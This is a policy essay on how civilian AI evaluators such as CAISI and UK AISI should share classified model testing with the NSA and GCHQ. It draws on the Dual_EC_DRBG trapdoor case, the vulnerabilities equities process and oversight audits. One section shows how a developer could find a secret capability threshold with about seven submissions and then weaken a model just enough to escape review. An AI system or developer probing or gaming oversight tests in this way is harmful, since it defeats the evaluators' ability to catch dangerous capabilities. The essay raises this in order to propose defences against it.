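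Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues propose running these tests on clusters of machines next. None of the published pilots used classified questions, and an agency would have to approve the whole system for secret material before a pilot could use them.

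The two sides also still have to negotiate who may see and keep the model's answers. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. NSA specialists would probably want to do the same, since it takes an expert to tell a working attack from one that only looks plausible. The developer would then have to decide whether the agency may keep thousands of answers from an unreleased model.

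### How seven answers reveal a threshold

Even a one-word result reveals some information. Suppose an agency scores models from 0 to 100 for hacking skill and calls a model "covered" if it reaches a secret threshold of 67. A developer can submit versions whose exact strength it knows, and learns only whether each one is covered. It can still narrow down the threshold by starting in the middle of the scale and halving the remaining range with each submission.

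| Strength of the version | Answer | Where the threshold can lie | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not covered | 50 to 100 | 50 |
| 75 | Covered | 50 to 75 | 25 |
| 62.5 | Not covered | 62.5 to 75 | 12.5 |
| 68.8 | Covered | 62.5 to 68.8 | 6.3 |
| 65.6 | Not covered | 65.6 to 68.8 | 3.1 |
| 67.2 | Covered | 65.6 to 67.2 | 1.6 |
| 66.4 | Not covered | 66.4 to 67.2 | 0.8 |

Each answer halves the 100-point range, so after *n* answers it is 100 ÷ 2ⁿ points wide. Six answers leave a range of 1.6 points and seven leave 0.8, so seven are enough to locate the threshold to within one point, wherever it lies.

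Executive Order 14409 creates some of the conditions for this. Under section 3, developers can ask the government whether "model(s) under development" are covered, so they may submit unfinished versions. Developers have many such versions. Trask and colleagues cite research which found that one laboratory tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before publishing the best score. The order sets no limit on submissions. The framework may set one, but it is unpublished. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of related records in September with nearly all of the content blacked out.

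A real developer would learn less than the one in the illustration. It wouldn't know how strong its versions are on the NSA's scale and would have to estimate this from public hacking tests. If those estimates were ten points too high or too low, its estimate of the threshold would be wrong by about as much, no matter how many versions it submitted. The threshold may also combine several skills, in which case no single number would describe it.

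The leak would still matter. A developer could weaken a model just enough to stay below the threshold and avoid a month's delay. A foreign intelligence service that stole both the models and the answers could learn how much hacking skill alarms the NSA. The questions would remain secret in both cases, which would limit the damage.

One way to deal with the leak is to publish the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public threshold that triggers a review, with classified tests behind it. Export controls already work this way. For decades the government published the length of encryption key or the computing speed at which its rules applied, but kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can look up the length of a key, whereas a model's hacking skill depends on the tools and time that testers give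 it. A public trigger for AI would have to be crude and would subject some harmless models to review. But developers would know when to expect a review, and the extra reviews seem worth accepting to remove the incentive to probe.

### Leaking less while telling developers what to fix

If the threshold stays secret, the agency can give less detailed answers, give fewer of them, or change the test. Each of these measures can also make it harder for an honest developer to fix a fault.

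A plain "covered" or "not covered" already gives little detail. If the agency added that a model was 12 points above the line, a developer who knew the model's strength would need one answer instead of seven to find the threshold. The agency could also make some answers wrong at random, a method similar to one statisticians use to protect personal data. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British government pilot in which an enclave added random noise to totals and hid any result below five. Noise works badly for a safety decision, though. If one answer in ten were wrong, a developer would need about 13 answers on average even with the best strategy, but the agency would also misjudge one model in ten.

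Limiting submissions has smaller drawbacks. Three answers narrow the threshold only to a 12.5-point range, which is too wide to be much help to a developer trying to stay just below it. Companies could get round a limit by pooling their answers, since four developers with two each would have eight. A strict limit would also punish a developer that fixed a fault and wanted to confirm the fix. It would be fairer to accept only versions that the developer seriously plans to release, allow one retest after repairs, and refuse near-copies.

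Changing the test makes old answers outdated. Suppose a developer has narrowed the threshold to a one-point range, and the agency then secretly moves it by up to five points either way. The threshold could now be anywhere in a range of about 11 points. New questions also prevent a model from doing well just because the old ones leaked into its training data. But if a model does badly in spring and well in autumn, the developer can't tell whether its repair worked or the test got easier. The agency can solve this by keeping some questions the same and reporting whether the model improved on those.

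How much a developer needs to know depends on what the test is for. Under the order, the label "covered" reflects a model's skill and determines whether the early-access arrangements apply, so a developer can plan a release knowing only the label. To repair a safeguard, a developer needs much more detail. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its filters' scores and speaking to them daily at critical times. The company found that long cooperation uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

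The agency should therefore send the verdict and the repair advice separately, and the advice should not mention the threshold. The table gives a suggested way to weigh what the agency might release.

| What the agency tells the developer | What the developer can do | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered" or "not covered" | Plan the release | Part of the remaining range for the threshold, on average half of it at most |
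| Distance from the threshold | Judge how far to restrict the model | The threshold itself |
| Kind of task, such as attacks on network equipment | Write its own tests of that kind | What the agency is interested in |
| How the user got past the safeguard | Repair the safeguard | Little, if the trick is common |
| The secret question and the model's answer | Reproduce the exact fault | The knowledge behind the question |

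For most faults, it should be enough to tell the developer the kind of task and the way past the safeguard. A developer with three releases a year would get at most six verdicts, including one repeat test for each release. In the illustration, six verdicts narrow the range to 1.6 points because each one halves it. Real releases rarely have the right strength to do that, so moving the threshold once a year would probably be enough.

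VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. A company whose model fails needs some explanation of why. Without one, it may restrict the wrong abilities or make the model worse at everything, including work that helps defenders.

A civilian body can help when even the kind of task is too sensitive to mention. A cleared CAISSI tester could read the questions the model failed at the NSA and write harmless ones that provoke the same fault. If the model had revealed a way round a step in making a toxin, the tester could write about an ordinary industrial chemical whose production involves a similar step. The NSA would check that the new questions revealed nothing sensitive, and the developer would then receive them in full. The developer could test each repair itself as often as it liked, without using up a submission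 or learning anything more about the threshold.

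## Keeping the civilian body independent and answerable to the public

A CAISSI tester who turns the NSA's secret questions into harmless ones has to trust that the NSA chose good questions. CAISSI's parent, NIST, has worked with the NSA on cryptography since the 1970s, which is the best-documented case of a civilian body relying on a security agency's advice.

### NIST and the NSA from 1977 to 1993

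The NSA both makes and breaks codes, so it wants to keep American communications secure and to read other countries'. Both aims may have shaped its advice on the Data Encryption Standard, which NIST (then the National Bureau of Standards) issued in 1977. The NSA suggested changes to the cipher's internal tables that protected it against an attack academics discovered only years later. It also argued for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, that he knew of no technical reason for the cut. Outsiders in 1977 had no way to tell which advice was helping them.

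In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA control over all government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the privacy group EPIC. Congress reversed this with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for protecting such information and limited the NSA to technical advice. The president could overrule a NIST standard, but had to do so personally, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

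NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum in March 1989 on how to carry out the Act. NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said it provided "a structure for discussions" when secret and civilian concerns conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The memorandum, reprinted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996), set up a working group of six, three from each agency, to review new security techniques for federal computers before NIST made them public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the matter to the defence and commerce secretaries, and from there it could go to the president. Nobody could act on the issue until it was resolved. NIST also promised to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms.

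Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the memorandum between NIST and the NSA seemed to give the NSA more than an advisory role. In his testimony, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989), he also warned that the president might use this route to block a standard without Congress hearing of it. NIST thought the review covered only proposed research projects. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay a project, and that the Commerce Department would have to appeal to the president to get it moving. He accepted that NIST might stay firmly in charge in practice, but wanted NIST's interpretation written into the memorandum.

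An AI agreement should reverse that default. If the two sides still disagree when the time runs out, the civilian body should be free to go ahead, provided it reveals nothing classified.

The arrangement soon caused a dispute over the Digital Signature Standard, a method of proving who sent an electronic message. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a campaign group, used freedom-of-information law to obtain documents about the standard. It concluded that the NSA had driven the choice of method and that NIST had tried to hide this. Banisar (1993), also writing for CPSR, described further documents suggesting that the NSA dominated civilian standard-setting. CPSR was not a neutral source, since it was suing the government. But because NIST had left critics to establish the NSA's role through a lawsuit, even useful advice looked suspicious.

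### How the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor could work

Computers make secret keys from random-looking numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages the keys protect. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating such numbers. The NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, said in a 2015 talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that NSA staff had also co-written the standard but that NIST listed them only in the acknowledgements.

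Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The generator also holds a secret number, *s*. In each round it adds Q to itself *s* times and outputs most of the digits of the result, *s*Q. It then computes *s*P the same way and derives its next secret number from that.

Normally, nobody can get from *s*Q to *s*P. But suppose whoever chose the points had first picked a private number *e* and set P = *e*Q. Then:

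*e* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*e*Q) = *s*P

That person could use one output to work out the generator's next secret number and predict every later output. With the smallest curve in the standard, the generator omits only 16 bits of each output, so the attacker would have to try about 65,000 possibilities (2¹⁶), which is easy for a computer. Omitting many more bits would have made the attack impractical.

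Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, while the standard was still a draft. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly less random than it should be, again because the generator held back too few bits. The NSA said this second problem didn't need fixing, and NIST accepted that. NIST added an optional procedure for choosing new points but recommended the NSA's points, and products seeking official validation had to include them. NIST kept the method partly because the Defense Department was already using it and partly because NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely.

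In September 2013 newspapers published NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. By then more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included the algorithm, and some versions of a popular software library used it by default. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor in it. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, and the NSA does not appear to have explained publicly how it chose the algorithm's points.

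NIST had plenty of contact with the NSA but could not check its advice. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, so it deferred to the NSA, which had many. Lack of expertise only partly explains this, because outsiders had already given NIST both warnings. A NIST employee told the 2014 reviewers that the staff had asked themselves whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. They could have answered the second question without judging the NSA's honesty. They could also have removed the doubt by choosing new points at random in a public procedure, which Felten thought would have been easy.

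A civilian AI body can use the same approach. Suppose the NSA advises CAISI to drop some test questions about router flaws because real attackers don't work that way. CAISI has no good way to find out whether the NSA has another motive, but it can consider whether dropping the questions could hide an AI skill that the NSA would prefer to keep quiet. If so, CAISI can keep the questions and report their scores separately.

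### The rules NIST adopted afterwards

The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST continue to seek the NSA's advice but be able to assess and reject it. Vint Cerf, one of the seven outside experts the committee consulted, wrote that NIST must not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto" by the NSA. The agencies had already replaced their memorandum in 2010. The new version kept the early review, but under the clause Felten quoted from it, a dispute no longer stopped NIST's work.

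NIST put another $6 million into its cryptography-related work and promised to disclose all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It also began setting up an appeals procedure, though only for complaints that it had not followed its own process (NIST, 2015).

The final rules in NIST (2016) require public acknowledgement of any contribution that significantly affects a standard. NIST will name the NSA as the designer of an algorithm even when the law prevents it from naming individual employees. If secret information changes a standard, NIST will try to publish a meaningful summary of that information. Technical staff still meet the NSA monthly, but NIST makes the final decision.

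Kelsey thought such changes might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG. He put more weight on independent expertise, a change in NIST's culture and a very different way of dealing with the NSA.

These rules would suit a civilian AI body, but it would also have to find people to look for its mistakes, because outsiders can't inspect a classified AI test. Cryptographic standards are public, so an outsider can find a weakness in one, as happened in 2005.

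### The US centre in 2026

The American AI centre's recent troubles came mainly from the White House. A week after the Commerce Department announced the centre's May testing agreements, the details had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was to last while agencies carried out the new executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

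The centre was also losing its directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre for a few months before resigning, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

Two former officials anonymously described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). There is no public evidence that the White House has done so, but making the reporting line formal would at least establish who may ask for changes and leave a record when they do.

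The centre's funding also weakens its independence. Its budget is usually given as $10 million, but Transformer put this year's funding at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. A body that depends on small yearly sums and a loan is in a poor position to oppose the people who decide its budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in the summer, would write the centre's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million.

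The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. When the AP asked the White House about the centre in the autumn, it received a general statement about the president's AI policy and no specific answers.

The centre has continued to publish some work. October's guidance on testing incidents appeared under the names of the centre, the NSA and CISA, and NSA (2026) promoted it as joint work. The centre's draft guidance on uplift followed in November. The halt therefore seems to cover assessments of particular models but not work on general methods. General guidance does not embarrass any company or reveal any model's weaknesses, so it is weak evidence that the centre could publish an unwelcome finding.

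### Arguments about secrecy and closer ties

The strongest objections to the new American system concern how little outsiders can learn about it. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. By contrast, regulators of medicines and cars publish at least some of their criteria, and outsiders can eventually review their records.

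Hickok also argued that people could not obtain the tests through freedom-of-information requests. That is probably true of the classified benchmark, but perhaps not of the framework that Protect Democracy is suing for.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A security agency has little reason to test whether a model treats job applicants unfairly. If the civilian body's best information and strongest supporters come from such agencies, it may gradually stop testing for this too.

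Critics raised similar concerns in Britain when UK AISI changed its name in February 2025. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that work "under the banner of security" could lead to superficial scrutiny and to systems being approved before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, which would be hard for UK AISI because it needs developers' cooperation to get access to their models.

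UK AISI's later work gives some reason to doubt Khlaaf's prediction about superficial scrutiny. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none from the American centre. This evidence concerns the institute's security work and is of little use for judging its scrutiny of other risks.

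There is a good case for keeping some of the work secret. Hickok accepted that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries learn which attacks the government can detect. The IAEA's history also suggests that agencies share less with bodies that can't keep secrets.

Closer ties can also bring influence. Some people told the Associated Press that working near the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer found that UK AISI, which works closely with the NCSC and has had a director from GCHQ, seemed to have more influence across government than the American centre. But UK AISI also had far more money and more than three times the staff, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from its connections and how much from its resources. Its example does suggest that a civilian body can work closely with security agencies and still produce findings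 that developers publish.

### When an agency wants to keep a flaw secret

An agency can have a conflict of interest even over weaknesses it didn't create. A model under test may find a flaw that the civilian body wants the manufacturer to repair and the agency wants to use, as in the example of the GCHQ secondee and the router.

The US government has a procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to respond. If they disagree about disclosure, they have seven more working days to discuss it. A review board then decides, by majority vote if necessary.

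The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, but also the Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments. It weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

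Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until someone stole its attack program. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

The process only partly suits AI testing. The review board was designed to meet about once a month and handle a modest number of flaws. The government's first published count was 39 disclosures in 2023. If one series of AI tests found 200 flaws and the board spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 50 hours. The charter also allows agreements with outside partners to restrict disclosure, so a careless confidentiality clause in a developer's testing agreement could keep a flaw from the company that needs to fix it.

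A trick for getting past a model's safeguards might not count as a flaw under the charter, because the charter excludes some misuse of a product's ordinary features. If the NSA learned of such a trick and wanted to use it on a foreign company's model, there may be no procedure for considering CAISSI's side.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. There appears to be no public rule on whether a flaw must go through the equities process before it reaches the clearinghouse, or whether an agency can hold it back.

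A liaison agreement can avoid much of this problem by settling in advance that, by default, flaws a civilian body finds should go to the manufacturer within, say, seven days. The agency could ask in writing for one short delay, and the head of the civilian body would decide. The charter appears to allow this, since it exempts flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly. But the arrangement would give the NSA another reason to get models directly from developers and run its own tests, where CAISI's rule would not apply.

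Britain's GCHQ published an outline of a similar process in 2018. The default is to disclose. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, reviews how the process works.

### Four safeguards against two failures

Four safeguards could protect a civilian body's independence, but no single one would have prevented both Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2026 halt to the centre's reports.

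| Safeguard | Dual_EC_DRBG | The 2026 halt to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | No help, because NIST was free to publish and published a bad standard | Strong help, if Congress put the right into law |
| In-house expertise | Could have given NIST the confidence to refuse | Little help, because the centre already had skilled staff |
| Public record of contacts | Would have shown readers how much the NSA contributed | Would have exposed the order, if the record covered the White House |
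| Cleared outside reviewers | Could have asked the NSA how it chose the points | Could have checked whether the reports contained secrets |

For the civilian body to have a right to publish, the agency's power to object must be limited. The agency could have ten working days to mark the sentences that would reveal a secret and give a reason for each. If it missed the deadline, the civilian body could publish. This would prevent the agency from using the review to suppress an embarrassing result.

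A memorandum between CAISSI and the NSA cannot bind the White House. Only Congress could require the centre to publish, for example, a summary of every test of a released model within 60 days, with the secret details in a classified annex. Even then, a president could replace the director with someone whose summaries revealed little. UK AISI has a similar weakness, because it is part of a government department and ministers could tell it to stop publishing.

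Expertise allows a civilian body to argue with an agency, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen. According to Transformer, the American centre employs some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government imposed export controls in June, yet its findings had little effect on the decision. In-house experts are still the best protection against bad advice, but the centre can't afford many.

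NIST eventually published an unusually full record of its contacts. Its web page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) links to emails, committee notes and the memorandum with the NSA. However, NIST released most of these documents in 2014, eight years after publishing the standard, in response to information requests.

A civilian AI body could publish a short quarterly log of requests from security agencies to change its tests or findings. An entry might read, "NSA, cyber test, asked for two changes, we made one." The log should also list requests from ministers or the White House. Agencies will worry that the log reveals their interests, but broad headings and fixed publication dates would hide most of that. People can avoid the log by telephoning, so staff would need a duty to record every such request, however it arrived.

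Outside reviewers need access to both organisations. The 2014 reviewers could examine NIST's process but not the NSA's, which was outside their remit. Nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting, and the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before they could read it. They could therefore establish how NIST went wrong but not what the NSA had intended.

Two or three cleared reviewers could do better if the civilian body appointed them for fixed terms and the agency could object only on security grounds. Their reports would mostly be secret, so the reviewers should have the right to publish one plain sentence, such as "We have read the reason for this change and do not find it convincing." The agencies would still have some hold over reviewers, because losing clearance could cut them off from secret work. Retired judges and scientists near the end of their careers may worry about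 that less than consultants who depend on government contracts.

### Which committees can see both sides

The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee NIST, which includes CAISI. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA. A member of the Science Committee can ask why CAISI changed a test but will rarely see the NSA report behind the change, while a member of an intelligence committee can ask for the report but may not know that the test exists.

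Some members of Congress sit on both an intelligence committee and a committee that oversees NIST, but mostly by chance. Each chamber reserves seats on its intelligence committee for members of its appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, but not for members of the one that oversees NIST. The appropriations committees fund both CAISI and the NSA, but through separate subcommittees. The Government Accountability Office can in principle examine both, though intelligence agencies have often resisted giving it access.

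This may change in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November and many of them have promised to investigate AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee but then lost the contest for party leader. To see both sides of the liaison, a new committee would need staff with security clearances and an explicit right to the NSA's files on AI testing.

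Existing committees could achieve much of this without a new body by asking both sides the same questions. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about limits on access to AI models and requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex "if necessary," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Science and Intelligence committees could send CAISSI and the NSA a joint letter every year, requesting the same form of reply and asking what advice passed between them and what changed as a result. Cleared staff from both committees could then compare the two replies.

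Britain has a similar division. The House of Commons committee on science and technology can question UK AISI's director in public but has no regular access to secret material. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, oversees GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 under a 2013 law and can examine secret evidence. It sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publication.

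The 2013 law lets the committee and the prime minister agree a memorandum that extends the committee's work to other security activities. The memorandum does not appear to list UK AISI, so adding the institute's classified work would need the prime minister's consent but no new law. The committee has complained that governments gave security work to ordinary departments without updating the memorandum. It can already examine the AI Threat Assessment Centre, because the centre is part of MI5, and could ask what UK AISI's experts contribute to it.

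The National Audit Office audits the accounts of both the agencies and the science department, so it could check whether either side was spending money on the liaison. But financial auditors are poorly placed to judge the quality of a chemistry test. If the prime minister leaves the memorandum unchanged, the intelligence committee could read GCHQ's comments on a draft test and the science committee could question the testers who received them, but neither committee could easily compare the comments with the testers' answers.

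## Checking whether the arrangement works

A committee that cannot read the secret part of a liaison will probably ask for numbers, such as how many meetings the two sides held. Those numbers are easy to supply, but a liaison can be busy without changing what anybody does. If UK AISI and GCHQ met every week for a year and exchanged 60 papers, but the testers ran the same tests they would have run anyway, the liaison would have had no effect on testing. Examples of real effects are testers rewriting a question, a cyber-defence team acting on a warning, or one side dropping a test because the other has already run it.

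Neither the Government Accountability Office (GAO) nor any inspector general appears to have published a review of CAISI's work with the security agencies. The best substitutes are audits of two older American schemes, one for sharing information about terrorism and one for sharing information about cyber attacks. Both schemes passed information to many recipients, whereas an AI liaison joins two or three bodies, so the auditors' methods are more useful here than their figures.

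### Twelve years on the high-risk list

In January 2005, GAO added the sharing of terrorism-related information to its list of government activities at high risk of failing. It did so because agencies had serious trouble getting useful information to state, local and other partners in time, according to GAO's *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*. Congress had just ordered the president to set up the Information Sharing Environment, a framework of common rules, standards and technology that a programme manager would run.

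GAO's *Information Sharing Environment* (2008) compared the programme's plans with standard management practice and drew on interviews with officials from five departments and agencies. The plan contained 89 tasks. Of the 48 due by June 2007, agencies finished 18 on time and another 15 by March 2008. But the programme's officials said that the 89 tasks left out much of the necessary work, so counting finished tasks would be misleading. One draft performance measure counted the organisations that had a procedure for handling reports of suspicious activity, but none measured what difference the reports made. GAO accepted that measuring results is hard.

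By 2012 twenty agencies were answering a questionnaire, which the programme turned into scores such as the percentage of agencies that followed its technical guidance when buying equipment. GAO then closed its recommendation for better measures. Such scores can show that agencies have adopted a scheme, but not that it changed how any detective worked. In another 2012 review, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security was starting to ask customers whether its information was useful but had no measure of how that information affected security.

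GAO removed terrorism-related information sharing from its High-Risk List in February 2017. Nextgov's *Federal Information Systems Hit 20 Years on GAO's High-Risk List* (2017) reports that it was the only area removed that year, and gives the five criteria for removal as leadership commitment, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* lists nine actions that satisfied the auditors. One was having, or "more fully developing", measures of how far sharing had improved. The removal is therefore good evidence that agencies had organised the work properly, but weaker evidence that the information changed what people did.

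The programme manager resigned in the same year, and the post was still empty in July 2022. Three of the programme's 16 objectives remained open in 2017. Agencies later ran projects related to all three, but GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023) found that nobody had assessed whether the projects brought the objectives any closer. Justice Department officials said this was the job of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). One ODNI office that worked on the projects said it had made no such assessments after 2017. The annual reports to Congress stopped after 2019. A liaison agreement should therefore assign evaluation to a named post, with a deputy who takes over when the post is vacant.

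The 2023 auditors also sought recipients' views by interviewing the directors of six fusion centres (state-run offices that collect and pass on information about threats) and local officials connected with two FBI terrorism taskforces. Five of the six directors and both taskforce groups said sharing had improved since 2017. All six directors stressed the value of having federal staff in their building or nearby, which supports the case for secondees and liaison officers. But GAO chose the centres partly on the advice of the association that represents them, and warned that the centres' views might not be typical.

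GAO finished this audit in November 2022 but could not publish it until June 2023, because ODNI spent the months in between checking the text for sensitive information. Several generations of AI models can come out in that time. Evaluations of an AI liaison need a deadline for this check, and the ten working days suggested earlier for test results would be suitable.

### Ten million indicators from mostly one company

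CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme passes technical signs of cyber attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, between organisations' computers. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
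| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Volume alone is a poor measure of whether the programme worked. The volume of information shared peaked in 2020, collapsed in 2022 and recovered in 2024. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported that during the growth of 2019 and 2020, the information was not always good enough to help recipients stop an attack. The collapse came when one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped sharing. The recovery mostly came from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of one main collection and 83% of the other. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

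The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which was a better warning. CISA officials said users complained less about the amount of material than about how hard it was to pick out what mattered to their industry. A tester would have the same complaint about an agency that forwarded every report mentioning AI.

The inspector general's own evidence about the programme's usefulness was limited. The auditors asked 135 participants for feedback and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those ten found the programme useful, but organisations that had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to reply. The auditors also examined 17 unclassified items from each of two years and judged that CISA had shared them promptly. The published findings give no times, so "promptly" could mean an hour or a week.

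CISA's classified work is closer to an AI liaison. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small group of infrastructure companies through a separate service. In 2024 it shared none, because it had decided that the likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. The number of people in private companies with active clearances still rose that year, from 1,819 to 1,991. Those clearances covered several programmes, so they were not necessarily wasted, but their number was a poor measure of how much classified information CISA was sharing through the service.

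CISA could at least weigh the cost against the benefit. The Record reported that an earlier audit had criticised the lack of information about the unclassified programme's funding. A civilian AI body should log the hours its cleared staff spend on liaison, because their time is the arrangement's main cost.

### Measures that reveal nothing secret

The inspector general published the number of classified indicators without revealing their contents, and a liaison can keep similar figures. The results in this table are invented.

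| Measure | How to record it | Result for one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to recipient | Start when someone realises that the finding matters to the other side, and stop when a person who can act on it reads it | Median 6 days, slowest 41 days |
| Requests answered | Count answers, refusals and silence separately | Of 20 requests, 14 answered, 4 refused, 2 ignored |
| Classified reports with a usable lower-level version | The agency counts the relevant reports, and the recipient judges the versions | Of 15 reports, 9 had a version and 5 versions were usable |
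| Decisions changed | Compare written plans from before and after the advice | Of 12 tests, 3 changed |

A finding that took 41 days could easily have arrived after the model's release, even though the median was a respectable six days. The recipient should judge what is usable, because the agency could truthfully say that 60% of its relevant reports had a lower-level version while the testers could use only a third. With only 20 requests, two more answers would raise the share answered from 70% to 80%, so comparing years makes more sense than comparing quarters.

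To find out whether advice changed a decision, testers need to write down their planned questions and risk rating before they see the agency's comments. A cleared colleague can then compare the plan with the final test. Without that record, an agency may claim credit for changes the testers had already decided to make. The two sides can count avoided duplication similarly, by exchanging lists of planned tests under broad headings and noting which ones either side dropped.

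The count of changed decisions can understate or overstate how well liaison is working. If GCHQ checks twelve tests carefully and finds nothing wrong with nine, the testers have learned something useful about those nine, so the log needs an entry for "checked and confirmed". The count can also include changes for the worse, such as NIST's acceptance of Dual_EC_DRBG, which would have been recorded as a success in 2006. Once a year, cleared reviewers should read a few of the changes in full and judge whether they improved the tests.

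Effective liaison also needs someone to act on the results. According to Transformer, the head of the American centre was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model at issue in the June export controls. A log that ended at "briefing delivered" would have recorded a success, even though the centre seems to have had little influence on the decision.

### Why partners hold back

All these figures depend on both sides reporting honestly, and each may have reasons not to. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, describes how governments break sharing agreements. A sender can invent or alter intelligence, withhold relevant information, or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass the material to others, either deliberately or through a spy in its ranks.

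Secrecy makes it hard to detect a partner that cheats. The recipient usually gets an analyst's conclusions without the raw material, and cannot check a source it knows nothing about. A government that suspects its partner can't easily complain in public, since it would have to reveal what the two were sharing. Walsh adds that the most valuable partners can do the most damage. When each side specialises and stops covering the other's subject, it can no longer notice that something is missing. A civilian AI body has this problem from the start, because it has never covered the security agency's subjects.

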